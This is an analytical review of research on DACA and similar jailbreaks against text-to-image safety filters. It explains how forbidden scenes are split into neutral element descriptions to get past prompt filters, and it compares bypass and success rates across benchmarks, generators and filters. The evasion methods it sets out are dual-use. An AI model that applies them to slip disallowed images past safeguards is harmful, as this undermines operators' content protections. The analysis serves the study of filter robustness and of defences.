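Two features of the test affect the comparison. The moderation service accepts only one picture at a time, so the researchers pasted each set into a composite. GPT-5.4's detection rate also fell, from 76% to 59%, when they gave it composites. In addition, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had helped to label the data. Lv and colleagues accepted an automatic label when these two models and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed, and asked people to decide the rest. On the automatically labelled sets, the models were therefore partly scored against their own answers.

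### More descriptions than a filter can learn

A relation between elements cannot be the whole explanation, because element decomposition also worked for copyrighted characters, where the character alone makes the picture forbidden. Deng and Chen's explanation, that there are many possible descriptions, fits these cases better.

Suppose there are 20 adequate ways to describe each of Anna's five elements. That gives 20⁵ = 3.2 million prompts for roughly the same picture, even without changing the order of the sentences. A filter that blocked 99.9% of them would still let 3,200 through, and the user needs only one of those.

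This count exaggerates the operator's difficulty, since a classifier can block many similar prompts together. But what the classifier blocks may not match what the ban covers. Deng and Chen, citing earlier research, point out that a filter can block one prompt and allow another with a similar meaning. Rewording a blocked prompt may therefore get it past the filter without changing the picture much.

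*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem with a filter that still uses a list of banned concepts but compares meanings instead of spellings. It adds a layer on top of the generator's text encoder and trains that layer to place a prompt close to any banned concept the prompt contains. The filter blocks any prompt that is closer than a fixed threshold to a listed concept. An operator can add a concept to the list without retraining the filter.

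To train the additional layer, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts centred on a banned concept, then write a safe twin of each that removed only the concept. If surprise parties were banned, one prompt might describe friends surprising Anna and its twin might describe them greeting her. The layer learns which words distinguish the two. The researchers tested it on prompts that named the concept, prompts that used synonyms, and prompts in which a program had replaced the concept with an optimised string. None of these prompts spread the concept over several individually harmless descriptions, the way DACA does.

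Zhang and colleagues measured how far learning carries over to new combinations by training two image filters on half of their data and testing them on the other half. One filter's detection rate rose from 21% to 91% when the same pairs of concepts appeared in both halves, and reached 68% when the test contained only new pairs. The second filter's rate rose from 25% to 85% with familiar pairs and reached 70% with new ones.

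Zhang and colleagues stress the drop on unfamiliar pairs. The improvement over the untrained filters is just as notable, because it means the filters had learned something more general than a list of pairs. But the first filter's F1 of 58% on new pairs implies a precision of about 50%, so about half the pictures it flagged were safe. The test used pictures, and a prompt filter would also have to handle the many ways a request can be worded.

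New combinations can also become offensive after training. A meme, for example, can give a harmless object a hateful meaning within weeks, which changes what a ban on hateful pictures has to cover.

### Different representations of one prompt

The third explanation is that the prompt filter and the image generator process the same text differently. The filter converts it into a decision about safety, while the generator converts it into a signal that guides the drawing. Li and colleagues call this mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy. The two typically split the text into pieces differently and use different encoders, so a change in wording may affect one much more than the other.

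Let x be the original prompt, x′ a reworded version and c a visual concept in the original. Let A_F(x, c) stand for how recognisable the concept is to the filter, and A_G(x, c) for how recognisable it is to the generator. In the ideal case for an attacker,

A_F(x′, c) ≪ A_F(x, c), while A_G(x′, c) ≈ A_G(x, c).

Splitting the request makes the forbidden concept much harder for the filter to recognise, but the generator still recognises it about as well. Nobody can observe either effect directly, so Li and colleagues estimate both with publicly available models.

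DACA fits this definition, except that the generator does not need to recognise c, here the surprise party, in Anna's reworded prompt. It only needs to draw the elements described, so A_G may be low for the text even though the picture clearly shows the party.

Some evidence suggests that generators work this way. Zhang and colleagues traced which words influenced which parts of the picture in FLUX.1, and found regions for the separate concepts but none for the harmful relation. They also found that CLIP placed the combined pictures near or between pictures of the separate concepts, not in a distinct unsafe group. Tracing words to regions cannot rule out that the model represents the relation in some other form, but it suggests that the generator's representation alone would not give a filter a ready-made warning signal.

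If different encoders were the main cause, giving the filter the generator's own encoder should largely solve the problem. *InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a system in which a small classifier uses the output of the generator's text encoder to sort prompts into unsafe, risky and benign. The system refuses unsafe prompts and adjusts the encoded text of risky ones to steer them towards a safe picture. It also checks every picture partway through generation.

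With five open generators, the system reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8%, as good as or better than a conventional setup with one filter before the generator and one after. It also disturbed 57.5% to 73.5% fewer harmless requests. These figures measure three safeguards working together, so they do not isolate the benefit of a shared encoder. The encoder's size may also explain the improvement. According to *InGuard*, services tend to filter with compact encoders because they are fast, and the generator's encoder is much larger, so a separate encoder of the same size might do just as well.

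The test also covered pornography, gore and five protected characters, mostly cases where one visible thing is enough to break the rule. It did not include scenes deliberately divided into harmless elements. A shared encoder can remove one source of mismatch between the filter and the generator, but the classifier would still have to learn that Anna's five elements together make a surprise party.

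### Judging what the user wants

A language model used as a filter can also take into account what a request is for. If Anna's prompt mentioned that her friends wanted to surprise her, the purpose would be obvious. Suppose such a statement is 1,000 times as common in prompts for surprise parties as in others. By itself, it would raise the probability that the prompt is for a surprise party from 1 in 1,000 to about 50%. Together with the five elements, if it were independent of them, it would raise the probability to 99.6%.

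Neutral description removes this evidence, so the filter has only the elements themselves. They give a probability of about 20%, or a different figure depending on how the elements are actually related.

The neutral style might itself be evidence of evasion. Suppose 90% of people trying to evade the ban write long, neutral descriptions, compared with 30% of other users. The style then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability of evasion from 20% to 42%, still below the threshold. This evidence weakens as more innocent users write the same way. Illustrators and film-makers have good reasons to specify who stands where, and DALL·E 3 itself expanded short requests into detailed descriptions. If 90% of innocent users also wrote like this, the style would provide no evidence.

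A capable model might still identify Anna's party from the arrangement of the scene, as most people would. Neutral description makes this harder but not impossible. Language models learn a good deal about which things go together, so they may come closer to the 89% in the favourable example than to 20%. How useful the check is in practice depends on how many harmless scenes the model would also misclassify.

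A user's intent also doesn't reliably show whether a picture is forbidden. One user might describe a childhood memory without realising that the picture would break the ban, and another might openly ask for a surprise party but get a picture of people having dinner. The benchmark in *InGuard* counts a request for one of the five protected characters as a violation, but treats a request for a lookalike with similar visual features as harmless. A filter that follows this policy has to accept some descriptions of a character's appearance, and two users could write the same description with different intentions.

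### Mosaic prompts

A theoretical argument suggests that no filter can fully prevent people from combining harmless parts. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a user who wants a forbidden text w from a language model. The user divides it into permitted expressions e₁ to eₙ and a structure S that says how they fit together:

w = S({e₁, e₂, …, eₙ})

The user then requests each expression in a separate conversation and assembles them afterwards. They call such requests mosaic prompts.

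Suppose a provider forbids its language model to help plan surprise parties. Tom asks in one conversation for a message inviting friends to come at seven, in another for a cake recipe, and in a third for an errand that will keep his flatmate out until eight. Each answer is acceptable on its own, and only Tom knows how they fit together, so the provider could judge every answer correctly and still help him plan the party.

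Glukhov and colleagues conclude that defending against split requests is futile in most cases, because the filter doesn't have access to the other pieces or the structure. A revised version, *Position* (2024), adds that users can divide the requests between several accounts or even several models, so that no provider can gather the full context.

The researchers acknowledge a limit to the argument. The method is useful only when the user knows the structure but lacks some of the pieces. Any useful model must be allowed to output letters, so in principle a user could obtain any forbidden text one letter at a time, but the user would already have to know the whole text. In the 2024 version, Glukhov and colleagues also state that they concentrate on worst cases.

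Other theoretical work concerns filters that check one prompt at a time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues examine how computationally difficult it is to recognise harmful prompts. According to a 2025 abstract, they can show that some language models have no efficient prompt filter. This result does not establish that any particular image service contains such a model, but it does give a reason not to expect a perfect prompt filter for every model.

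Element decomposition resembles a mosaic prompt in that permitted parts add up to something forbidden. But Tom takes three answers away and combines them himself, whereas Anna's friend submits all the elements in one prompt and the generator combines them. The provider therefore has every piece, and it also has the assembled picture before the user receives anything. It can calculate the image filter's verdict on that picture, written H(G(x)) in the service rule. The main premise of the mosaic argument, that the filter cannot examine the pieces together, does not hold here.

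A filter that checks the picture can still miss its meaning. The best image filter on TwoHamsters missed almost half of the harmful combinations, and the picture lacks some of the context that a frank request would have supplied. Better models can reduce these recognition failures, whereas the failure in Tom's case results from the provider's position.

The same holds when a service merges pictures that a user uploads, or adds an element to an existing picture. With GPT-image-2, Zhang and colleagues obtained the unacceptable combination in 67% of 510 attempts to merge two harmless pictures and in 30% of attempts to add an element to a harmless picture. Editing failed more often largely because only 41% of the edited pictures contained both concepts. In each case, the provider could still have checked the final picture.

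The original argument applies again if the user combines the pictures. Someone could request a picture of Anna at a door and another of people behind a sofa, then join them in an editing program. The provider would have only two harmless pictures to inspect, and the user would have to match the lighting, scale and perspective by hand.

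## A 2025 benchmark: which kinds of filter are affected

When DALL·E 3 or Midjourney refused a prompt, Deng and Chen could not tell which check had blocked it. Zhang and colleagues, who posted the T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark in October 2025, chose the filters themselves. They tested DACA against a word list, a text classifier and two image filters, separately and then all together. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022.

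### Collecting and checking the prompts

The researchers derived 14 risk categories from the usage policies of four image services and three technology companies. The categories cover pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright and politics.

They then collected 12,251 candidate prompts. Many of the prompts for pornographic, violent and disturbing pictures came from existing datasets. For copyright, GPT-4o wrote about 2,000 prompts based on pictures of 203 cartoon characters and the logos of 200 companies. For illegal activities, it listed things that might be visible in such scenes and combined them at random.

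A language model polished the wording, and the researchers removed prompts that were too similar to others. GPT-4o assigned the categories, and people checked its choices. Two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, then each generated two pictures per prompt. Reviewers discarded any prompt that had not produced the intended content, which left 6,432 prompts, just over half of the candidates. They also recorded what made each remaining prompt's pictures risky.

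The benchmark's main measure is the risk ratio, the share of prompts that give at least one risky picture in two attempts. With no filter, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a risk ratio of 0.790. If the two pictures were independent, a 54% chance of each being risky would give about the same result, since 1 − 0.46² ≈ 0.79.

A model judges each picture by looking for the details that the reviewers recorded. The risk ratio is therefore an attack success rate and is not comparable with the bypass rates that Deng and Chen reported for DALL·E 3.

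### The filters without an attack

For the attack test, Zhang and colleagues drew a smaller sample of 700 prompts, 50 from each category. The table gives the risk ratios for the whole benchmark and the sample as percentages. "Pornography filter" is the image filter that works well mainly on pornography, and Q16 has roughly the opposite strengths.

| Filter | All prompts, unaltered | Sample, unaltered | Sample, with DACA |
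|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Word list | 11.9 | 2 | 10 |
| Text classifier | 17.0 as printed, 24.7 recalculated | 19 | 27 |
| Pornography filter | 66.2 | 67 | 75 |
| Q16 | 51.0 | 47 | 56 |
| All four combined | 8.9 | 0 | 3 |

The printed average for the text classifier, 17.0%, is probably a mistake. The classifier's rates for the 14 categories average 24.7%, and 17.0% is its rate for the last category, political metaphors, so someone may have copied the wrong number. The averages for the other filters agree with their category rates.

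The researchers tailored the word list to the benchmark. Of its 1,082 entries, 840 cover the political figures, logos and cartoon characters that appear in the prompts. Many of the others are words that occurred often in risky prompts, including very common ones such as "dark", "bag" and "store". A service that used this list would refuse requests for pictures of a dark forest or a grocery store.

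Combining all four filters improved on the word list by only three percentage points. The combination might also refuse many more harmless requests. If each filter refused 5% of harmless requests, independently of the others, the combination would refuse 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%.

### What DACA added

DACA's results should be compared with those for the unaltered requests in the same sample. Against the word list, DACA succeeded 10% of the time, while the unaltered requests succeeded only 2% of the time. The 11.9% success rate for the whole benchmark is higher than DACA's, but it includes requests outside the sample.

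That difference between the sample and the whole benchmark is very unlikely to be chance. With the word list in place, 22% of all the prompts for weapons and conflicts produced a risky picture, but none of the 50 in the sample did. A random sample of 50 would produce no risky pictures about four times in a million. The researchers may have changed the list or chosen the sample differently from how they describe it.

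DACA raised the number of successes out of 700 requests from 17 to 70 against the word list, from 134 to 190 against the text classifier, from 471 to 524 against the pornography filter and from 327 to 390 against Q16. Each gain is 8 or 9 percentage points. Against the combined filter, the number rose from 1 to 18, a gain of just over 2 points. The supplement calls the combined filter "Resemble", but this is evidently the main paper's "Ensemble" filter.

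The gains were modest but strangely consistent. DACA did at least as well as the unaltered requests in all 70 comparisons (14 categories across five filters), and so did the other four attacks in the test. Rewriting ought to have made some requests fail that would otherwise have succeeded, since many of the pictures in Deng and Chen's early test lacked the intended content.

Zhang and colleagues probably counted a request as successful if either the original or the rewritten prompt worked. They define an attack as rewriting a prompt that the filter has blocked, so they would have had no reason to rewrite one that had already succeeded. On this reading, DACA's 10% against the word list consists of 17 requests that succeeded without rewriting and 53 of the remaining 683, so rewriting would have worked for about 8% of the requests that had failed.

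### Gains without much to evade

Part of DACA's gain did not come from evading filters. The pornography filter has little effect on the 12 categories other than pornography, lowering their average risk ratio only from 76% to 75% on the whole benchmark. Yet DACA raised their average from 77% to 85% in the sample.

Pictures of illegal trade are the clearest example. With no filter, 53% of the prompts for them produced a risky picture, and with the pornography filter 49% did, so the filter was stopping very few. With DACA, the rate in the sample still rose from 48% to 72%. Most of the newly successful requests had probably failed before because Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew nothing recognisable as illegal trade.

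Detailed descriptions may have helped by telling the generator what to draw. Extra attempts may also have helped, since each rewritten prompt produced two new pictures. The researchers could have separated these effects by generating two more pictures from each original prompt. Without that comparison, even the gains against the text classifier may be partly due to the extra attempts.

### Which categories gained most

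Eight of the 14 columns in the supplement's results by category appear to have the wrong headings. As printed, 16% of the unaltered logo requests got past the text classifier and produced a risky picture, compared with 63% on the whole benchmark. If the columns follow the order in the paper's chart of the same results, the logo figure is 66%, and the other categories also fit much better. The table below uses the chart's order and shows how many percentage points DACA added. Each request accounts for 2 points.

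| Category | Word list | Text classifier | Pornography filter | Q16 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and conflicts | 22 | 22 | 6 | 20 | 8 |
| Illegal trade | 2 | 14 | 24 | 20 | 0 |
| Other disturbing content | 10 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Terrifying content | 8 | 16 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Cartoon characters | 14 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Theft and robbery | 10 | 2 | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| Other illegal content | 16 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
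| Drug crimes | 4 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Borderline pornography | 6 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Bloody content | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Political figures | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Political metaphors | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Logos | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Explicit pornography | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Weapons and conflicts gained most on average, and explicit pornography gained least. Neither result depends on the corrected headings. Both fit the explanation that DACA works best when an interaction, rather than a single element, makes the picture forbidden.

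This explanation fits disturbing pictures less well. A single monster can make a picture terrifying without any forbidden relation between its elements, but DACA still gained 14 to 16 points on these pictures against the text classifier and Q16. Part of the reason may be that a monster can be described in many ways, and the text classifier had learned only some of them.

Logos and cartoon characters are each forbidden because of one recognisable thing, which can be hard to reproduce from a description of its appearance. With the word list in place, DACA succeeded with 7 of the 50 characters and none of the 50 logos. A character may be recognisable from its clothes and colours even if the drawing is inexact, but a logo depends on precise shapes and often on lettering, which older generators draw badly.

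Some gains are small only because DACA had little room to improve. With the pornography filter, 94% of the unaltered political metaphors already produced risky pictures, so DACA could add at most 6 percentage points. Differences of one or two requests also mean little, since each category has only 50.

### Nonsense words and fluent rewording

Zhang and colleagues conclude that word lists are vulnerable to nonsense words, while filters that classify meaning are vulnerable to rewording by a language model. Nonsense words can keep the risky meaning that a classifier detects, but fluent rewording can imply the forbidden content without the phrases the classifier associates with it.

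The results only partly support this. The table compares DACA with the two nonsense-word methods and with PGJ and MJA, two other attacks that use a language model. Its figures are risk ratios in percent.

| Attack | Word list | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 19 |
| MMA-Diffusion (nonsense words) | 64 | 23 |
| SneakyPrompt (nonsense words) | 17 | 40 |
| DACA (language model) | 10 | 27 |
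| PGJ (language model) | 22 | 27 |
| MJA (language model) | 41 | 52 |

MMA-Diffusion fits the conclusion very well, gaining 61 points against the word list and only 4 against the classifier. SneakyPrompt, which also uses nonsense words, contradicts it. SneakyPrompt did better against the classifier than against the list, and it beat DACA against the classifier.

The three language-model attacks all had higher risk ratios against the classifier than against the word list, but the classifier also let more of the unaltered requests through. Compared with the unaltered requests, MJA gained 39 points against the word list and 33 against the classifier, PGJ gained 19 and 7, and DACA gained about 8 against each. The test therefore does not show that fluent rewording in general helps more against classifiers than against word lists. MMA-Diffusion was the best attack against the word list, and MJA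 was the best against the classifier.

DACA was the weakest of the five attacks against the word list, even though its Polisher is supposed to remove suspicious terms. This may be because the list includes common words. A neutral description of Anna's friends hiding in their living room might well use the word "dark", and the list would then block the prompt. A shorter list of plainly offensive words would cause fewer false refusals but would probably also stop fewer of DACA's prompts.

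DACA was again the weakest against the combined filter, at 3%, while MJA reached 25%. To succeed, a prompt had to avoid the listed words, get past the classifier and produce a risky picture that neither image filter flagged. MJA's result makes it doubtful that four simple filters would stop a better rewriting method than DACA.

### What an old generator can show about current services

The researchers could change one filter and keep everything else the same, so the benchmark is better evidence of how individual filters differ than the DALL·E 3 test is. It is much weaker evidence of how often DACA would work on a current service.

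None of the filters in the attack test was a general-purpose language model, the kind of check Deng and Chen designed DACA to get past, and none checked for gibberish. MMA-Diffusion's 64% against the word list is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a service that rejects incoherent prompts. The test also didn't measure the main advantage of DACA's fluent sentences over nonsense words.

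The generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, is also old. In a comparison without filters, Zhang and colleagues found that newer models drew many of the risky scenes more reliably. Prompts for illegal trade succeeded 53% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 80% with HiDream and 83% with CogView4. For theft and robbery, the figures were 73%, 96% and 86%. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also scored highly, but the researchers had selected the prompts using pictures from those two models, which gave those models an advantage. For explicit pornography, however, HiDream and CogView4 both had lower rates than Stable Diffusion 1.4, which drew it for 98% of the prompts.

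DACA especially benefits from a better image generator, because the generator has to put all the elements in the right places. A prompt that gets past the filters but produces a muddled picture with Stable Diffusion 1.4 might produce the intended scene with a newer model.

The old model also cuts off long prompts. Its CLIP text encoder accepts 77 tokens, including one marker at each end, so standard software discards any part of the description beyond 75 tokens. Most of the original requests should have fitted, because Zhang and colleagues had the language model keep the polished prompts within 70 tokens. DACA generally makes a prompt longer, so some of its descriptions may have lost their endings.

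Suppose the Assembler writes four 25-token passages for Anna's party, three about the people and one about the room. The generator never receives the last 25 of these 100 tokens. DACA's procedure puts the background last, so the picture could lose the living room and the strip of coloured letters. The word list would still check the full text, and it could refuse the prompt because of a word the generator would never have received.

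The effect on the text classifier is less clear. Zhang and colleagues say it uses CLIP's text encoder, which would give it the same limit. Deng and Chen describe the same open-source classifier as a version of DistilBERT, which can read several times as much text. If Deng and Chen are right, the classifier judged elements that the generator could not draw. Either way, any cut to the prompts would have made DACA's pictures less complete, so its results might have been better with a generator that reads the whole prompt.

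## A 2026 re-test: passing the filter without getting the picture

In August 2026, Li and colleagues tested DACA on mostly newer generators than those in the 2025 benchmark, and with a filter based on a language model. They also counted how many prompts passed the filter and how many of those then produced an unsafe picture.

### 150 requests and six combinations

The test used 150 forbidden requests. Of these, 120 asked for adult content and came from LAION-5B, a large public collection of captioned pictures. The other 30 came from an existing research set and covered violence, politics, racial discrimination and what the researchers call inauthentic descriptions.

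Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite each request using DACA's original procedure, then sent the results to two prompt filters. These were a text classifier based on DistilBERT and ShieldGemma, a language model that Google trained to judge whether content breaks a safety policy. They tested each filter with three open generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Stable Diffusion XL. These six combinations had no image filter, so their bypass rates measure only the prompt filter. They also tested a sample of the requests on GPT-image-2, OpenAI's commercial model, with whatever checks OpenAI applied.

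The researchers checked the finished pictures with two detectors. MHSC is a classifier trained on AI-made pictures, and Q16 had been used as an image filter in the 2025 benchmark. They generated one or four pictures for each prompt and counted an attack as successful if the detector flagged at least one. The table gives DACA's results as percentages of all requests, with the MHSC figure before the slash and the Q16 figure after it. The last column is the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the original requests.

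| Prompt filter | Generator | Passed | Success, one picture | Success, four pictures | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 34.0 | 2.0 / 4.7 | 6.7 / 8.7 | 0.252 |
| Text classifier | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 34.0 | 6.7 / 8.7 | 10.7 / 12.0 | 0.248 |
| Text classifier | Stable Diffusion XL | 34.0 | 4.0 / 9.3 | 6.0 / 9.3 | 0.244 |
| ShieldGemma | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 59.3 | 8.7 / 9.3 | 13.3 / 17.3 | 0.266 |
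| ShieldGemma | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 59.3 | 10.7 / 12.0 | 17.3 / 17.3 | 0.266 |
| ShieldGemma | Stable Diffusion XL | 59.3 | 8.7 / 14.7 | 10.7 / 17.3 | 0.265 |
| OpenAI's checks | GPT-image-2 (sample) | 93.3 | 0.0 / 2.2 | 2.2 / 13.3 | 0.219 |

With the open generators, 51 of the 150 prompts passed the classifier and 89 passed ShieldGemma. Even with four pictures per prompt, only 9 to 26 requests produced at least one picture that a detector flagged.

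Li and colleagues describe ShieldGemma as the harder filter to get past, and for most of the attacks they tested it was. But DACA's prompts passed ShieldGemma far more often than they passed the small classifier. The researchers did not measure false refusals, so this result doesn't show that the classifier is the better filter.

### Most prompts that passed never worked

The filters let through very different numbers of prompts, but the share of those prompts that worked was about the same. Averaged over the three generators and two detectors, 26% of the prompts that passed the classifier produced a flagged picture within four attempts, as did 26% of those that passed ShieldGemma. The classifier blocked 38 more prompts than ShieldGemma but prevented only about ten more successes.

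Bad luck in generating the pictures does not explain the failures. About 17.5% of the prompts that passed the filter succeeded with a single picture. If every prompt had had the same chance of success, and each picture had been an independent attempt, four pictures would have raised that share to about 54%. It rose only to 26%, which means that the successes came from a minority of prompts that worked fairly reliably, and most of the others would probably have kept failing.

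Li and colleagues did not report what the original requests would have produced without a filter. That control would have shown whether the generators could draw these scenes and whether the detectors could recognise them. The results for MMA-Diffusion, one of the nonsense-word methods, make it likely that they could. With ShieldGemma and Stable Diffusion 1.5, 48 of its requests got past the filter, and 46 of those produced a flagged picture. Although MMA-Diffusion had the advantage of optimising its strings on that generator's own text encoder, the generator still drew such pictures and the detectors recognised them.

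### What neutral wording leaves out

According to the researchers, DACA keeps enough of the text to get past the filter but loses the visual content the generator needs. In the party example, the new prompt might describe the friends as sitting low beside a sofa. The prompt would pass, but the picture might show five people having a quiet evening at home.

Adult content is especially easy to lose in this way. If the Decomposer adds clothing to a request for nudity, as it did in Deng and Chen's own example, the image is harmless no matter how well the generator follows the prompt.

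Another test gives indirect evidence of such losses. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) includes DACA in a comparison on 400 requests, 100 each for sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content. In one set-up, the only safeguard on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was an image filter that mainly recognises sexual pictures. The researchers generated four pictures from each unaltered sexual request with the safeguards off, then ran this filter on them. It flagged at least one picture for 78% of the requests, or about 32% per picture if the four were independent.

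After DACA rewrote the 400 requests, 99% passed the same filter, so it blocked about six at most. Even if all six were sexual requests, that is fewer than the about 32 blocks the original wording would have led to with one picture per request. DACA does not adapt its prompts to an image filter, so the most likely reason for the drop is that most of the pictures were no longer recognisably sexual.

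GPT-5.4 may have contributed to the loss. Its own safety training might lead it to tone down a request more than DACA's instructions require, or to decline to describe part of it. If the program mistakenly passed on a refusal as the prompt, the refusal would get through the filter. Li and colleagues do not report how often GPT-5.4 declined, and they did not try a second rewriting model, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from DACA and how much from GPT-5.4.

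### Categories, prompt length and detector error

The gap between passing and succeeding was much smaller in the 2025 comparison. Against a text classifier, 33% of DACA's prompts passed and 22% or 25% succeeded, depending on the judge. On DALL·E 3, 26 of 40 requests passed and 16 or 20 succeeded. So between three fifths and four fifths of the prompts that passed also succeeded, compared with about a quarter in 2026.

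The mix of requests may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Adult content made up 80% of the 2026 requests but only 25% of the 2025 ones, and *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* reports lower success with sexual and illegal content for every method. With the image filter just described, a language model judged 324 of the 400 requests from 2025 (81%) successful. Even if all 300 non-sexual requests succeeded, at least 24 of the 100 sexual ones must have too. Applied to the 2026 mix, these rates would give 0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 100%, or 39%, which is still above 26%.

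However, that judge had a low bar for calling a picture unsafe. It needed to answer yes to only two of three questions, and two of those asked only about general safety and ethical concerns. Conventional image classifiers, which were stricter, counted 70% of the requests as successful, and that could be true even if every sexual request failed. So the mix of requests may explain much of the difference, and the low success rates of 2026 are mainly evidence about adult content. They are weak evidence about violence or crime, which suit DACA better.

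Prompt length seems to matter less. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL cut off long prompts, as version 1.4 did in the 2025 benchmark, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 has an additional text encoder that accepts longer ones. If cut-off descriptions were the main problem, version 3.5 should have done far better than the other two. Its success rate with four pictures averaged 14.3%, compared with 11.5% for version 1.5 and 10.8% for XL. Part of that small advantage may reflect a better generator.

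Detector error cannot explain the gap either. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well image classifiers recognise unsafe pictures, and MHSC had an F1 of 0.815 on AI-made sexual pictures. Since precision cannot exceed 100%, that F1 requires a recall of at least 69%, so MHSC missed at most 31% of them. MHSC flagged the most requests, 26 of 150, when ShieldGemma was combined with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Correcting for a 31% miss rate would raise that count to about 38, or 25%, which is still well below the 59% that passed the filter. DACA's pictures may be harder to judge than those in the benchmark, but MHSC would have to miss a far larger share of them to explain the gap.

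Q16 is a stranger choice for this test, because Qu and colleagues do not list sexual content as something it covers. It does flag some, since at least 16 of MMA-Diffusion's 46 successes by Q16's count must have been adult requests; only 30 of the test's requests were of other kinds. With either detector, a picture of a forbidden scene other than the one requested would also count as a success.

### GPT-image-2 and a sample of 45

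On GPT-image-2, DACA had its highest bypass rate and its lowest success rate. Li and colleagues do not give the sample size, but their percentages imply that it was 45. The lowest non-zero rate is 2.22%, which is 1 in 45, and no smaller sample would give that figure. All 30 rates they report for the service, covering DACA and five other attacks, are multiples of 1/45. A sample of 90 would also fit, but only if all 30 counts were even.

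With 45 requests, DACA's results become small counts:

- 42 prompts passed.
- With one picture per prompt, MHSC flagged none and Q16 flagged one.
- With four pictures per prompt, MHSC flagged pictures for one request and Q16 for six.

The success rates of 0% and 2.2% differ by a single picture, and those of 2.2% and 13.3% differ by five requests. If Q16's six requests include the one that MHSC flagged, the two detectors disagree on five. Even if both were equally inclined to flag a picture, one detector would account for all five disagreements about 6% of the time. The rates are also imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for none out of 45 extends to about 8%, and for six out of 45 it runs from about 5% to 27%.

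Even so, the low success rate is probably not just chance. If DACA's prompts had worked as often as they did with the open generators, about seven of the 42 single pictures would have been flagged, but at most one was. This estimate assumes that the sample had roughly the same mix of requests as the full set, which the researchers do not state.

OpenAI's image filter cannot be the main reason, because a blocked picture would have counted as a refusal and the service refused only three of the 45 prompts. For nearly all the others, it must have drawn a picture that passed its own filter.

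The model may have made the requests safe while carrying them out. ChatGPT Images 2.0 runs on the GPT Image 2 model, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the tool describes a test with 3,112 prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. Before any blocking, 22.0% of the pictures in the standard mode broke the rules, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode, which reasons about a request before drawing it. OpenAI attributes the difference to training that teaches the thinking model to turn such requests into safe ones.

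At the standard mode's rate, about ten of 45 pictures would have broken the rules, and the checks would have had to block nearly all of them. Three refusals fit the thinking mode better, but they would also fit the standard mode if the prompts had little forbidden content left. Li and colleagues do not say which mode they used, or whether they used ChatGPT at all. They cite OpenAI's documentation for developers, and the API may not have the same safeguards as ChatGPT.

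The open generators help separate these explanations because they draw whatever text they receive. About three quarters of the prompts that passed the filter also failed on these generators, so the rewriting must cause much of the loss. The further drop on GPT-image-2 is probably due in part to the service.

A 93% bypass rate therefore does not show that OpenAI's checks were weak. If the prompt for Anna's party has become so vague that it produces a picture of dinner guests, the service is right to accept it, but this still counts as a filter failure in the bypass rate. OpenAI has also since released a successor to the tested system, ChatGPT Images 2.5, and describes additional safeguards in it.

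### The 2024 re-test

An earlier re-test gives a much higher figure for DACA, but it measured something else. In *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested DACA on six image generators using 100 requests written by GPT-4, 20 each for discrimination, illegal activity, pornography, invasion of privacy and violence. DACA's average score was 0.66.

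| Generator | DACA prompts that passed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100 |
| Tongyi Wanxiang (Alibaba) | 98 |
| DALL·E 3 | 84 |
| CogView3 | 82 |
| DALL·E 2 | 30 |
| Hunyuan (Tencent) | 2 |

None of the six generators had a result close to the average. Huang and colleagues attribute the two lowest results to length limits, reported as 1,000 tokens for DALL·E 2 and 256 for Hunyuan. Some of DACA's prompts exceeded 1,000 tokens, while an ordinary request has a few dozen. A service that rejects a prompt for its length has not detected forbidden content. Without these two generators, the average rises to 91%.

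Stable Diffusion XL, by contrast, inflates DACA's average. All five attacks in the comparison scored 100% on it, including one that scored only 14% on DALL·E 3. It is an open model that people can run without a service's checks, so there was probably little filtering to get past. Leaving out only this generator lowers DACA's average to 59%.

The paper reports an "attack success rate", but this is a bypass rate, defined as the share of attack prompts that get past the detector. Nobody judged whether the pictures were unsafe. The researchers had a model caption each picture and compared the captions with the original requests. DACA scored between 0.28 and 0.36 on five of the generators, about the same as the other attacks, and the researchers took these scores to mean that the pictures basically matched the requests. Like CLIP similarity, the scores do not show whether the pictures contained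 the forbidden content.

### Which figures can be compared

The 66% from 2024 corresponds to the 2026 bypass rates of 34%, 59% and 93%. Most of the gap between it and the 2026 success rates of 6% to 17% comes from counting two different things, so the gap doesn't show that DACA stopped working in two years.

The bypass rates also do not form a trend, because the two tests used different mixes of requests. Pornography accounted for a fifth of the requests in 2024, while adult content, which services block most readily, accounted for four fifths in 2026. If GPT-4's bypass rates from the original DALL·E 3 test applied to the 2026 mix, the overall rate would be about 52%, between the results for the two open filters. The lower rates in 2026 therefore do not necessarily show that filters had become better at blocking DACA.

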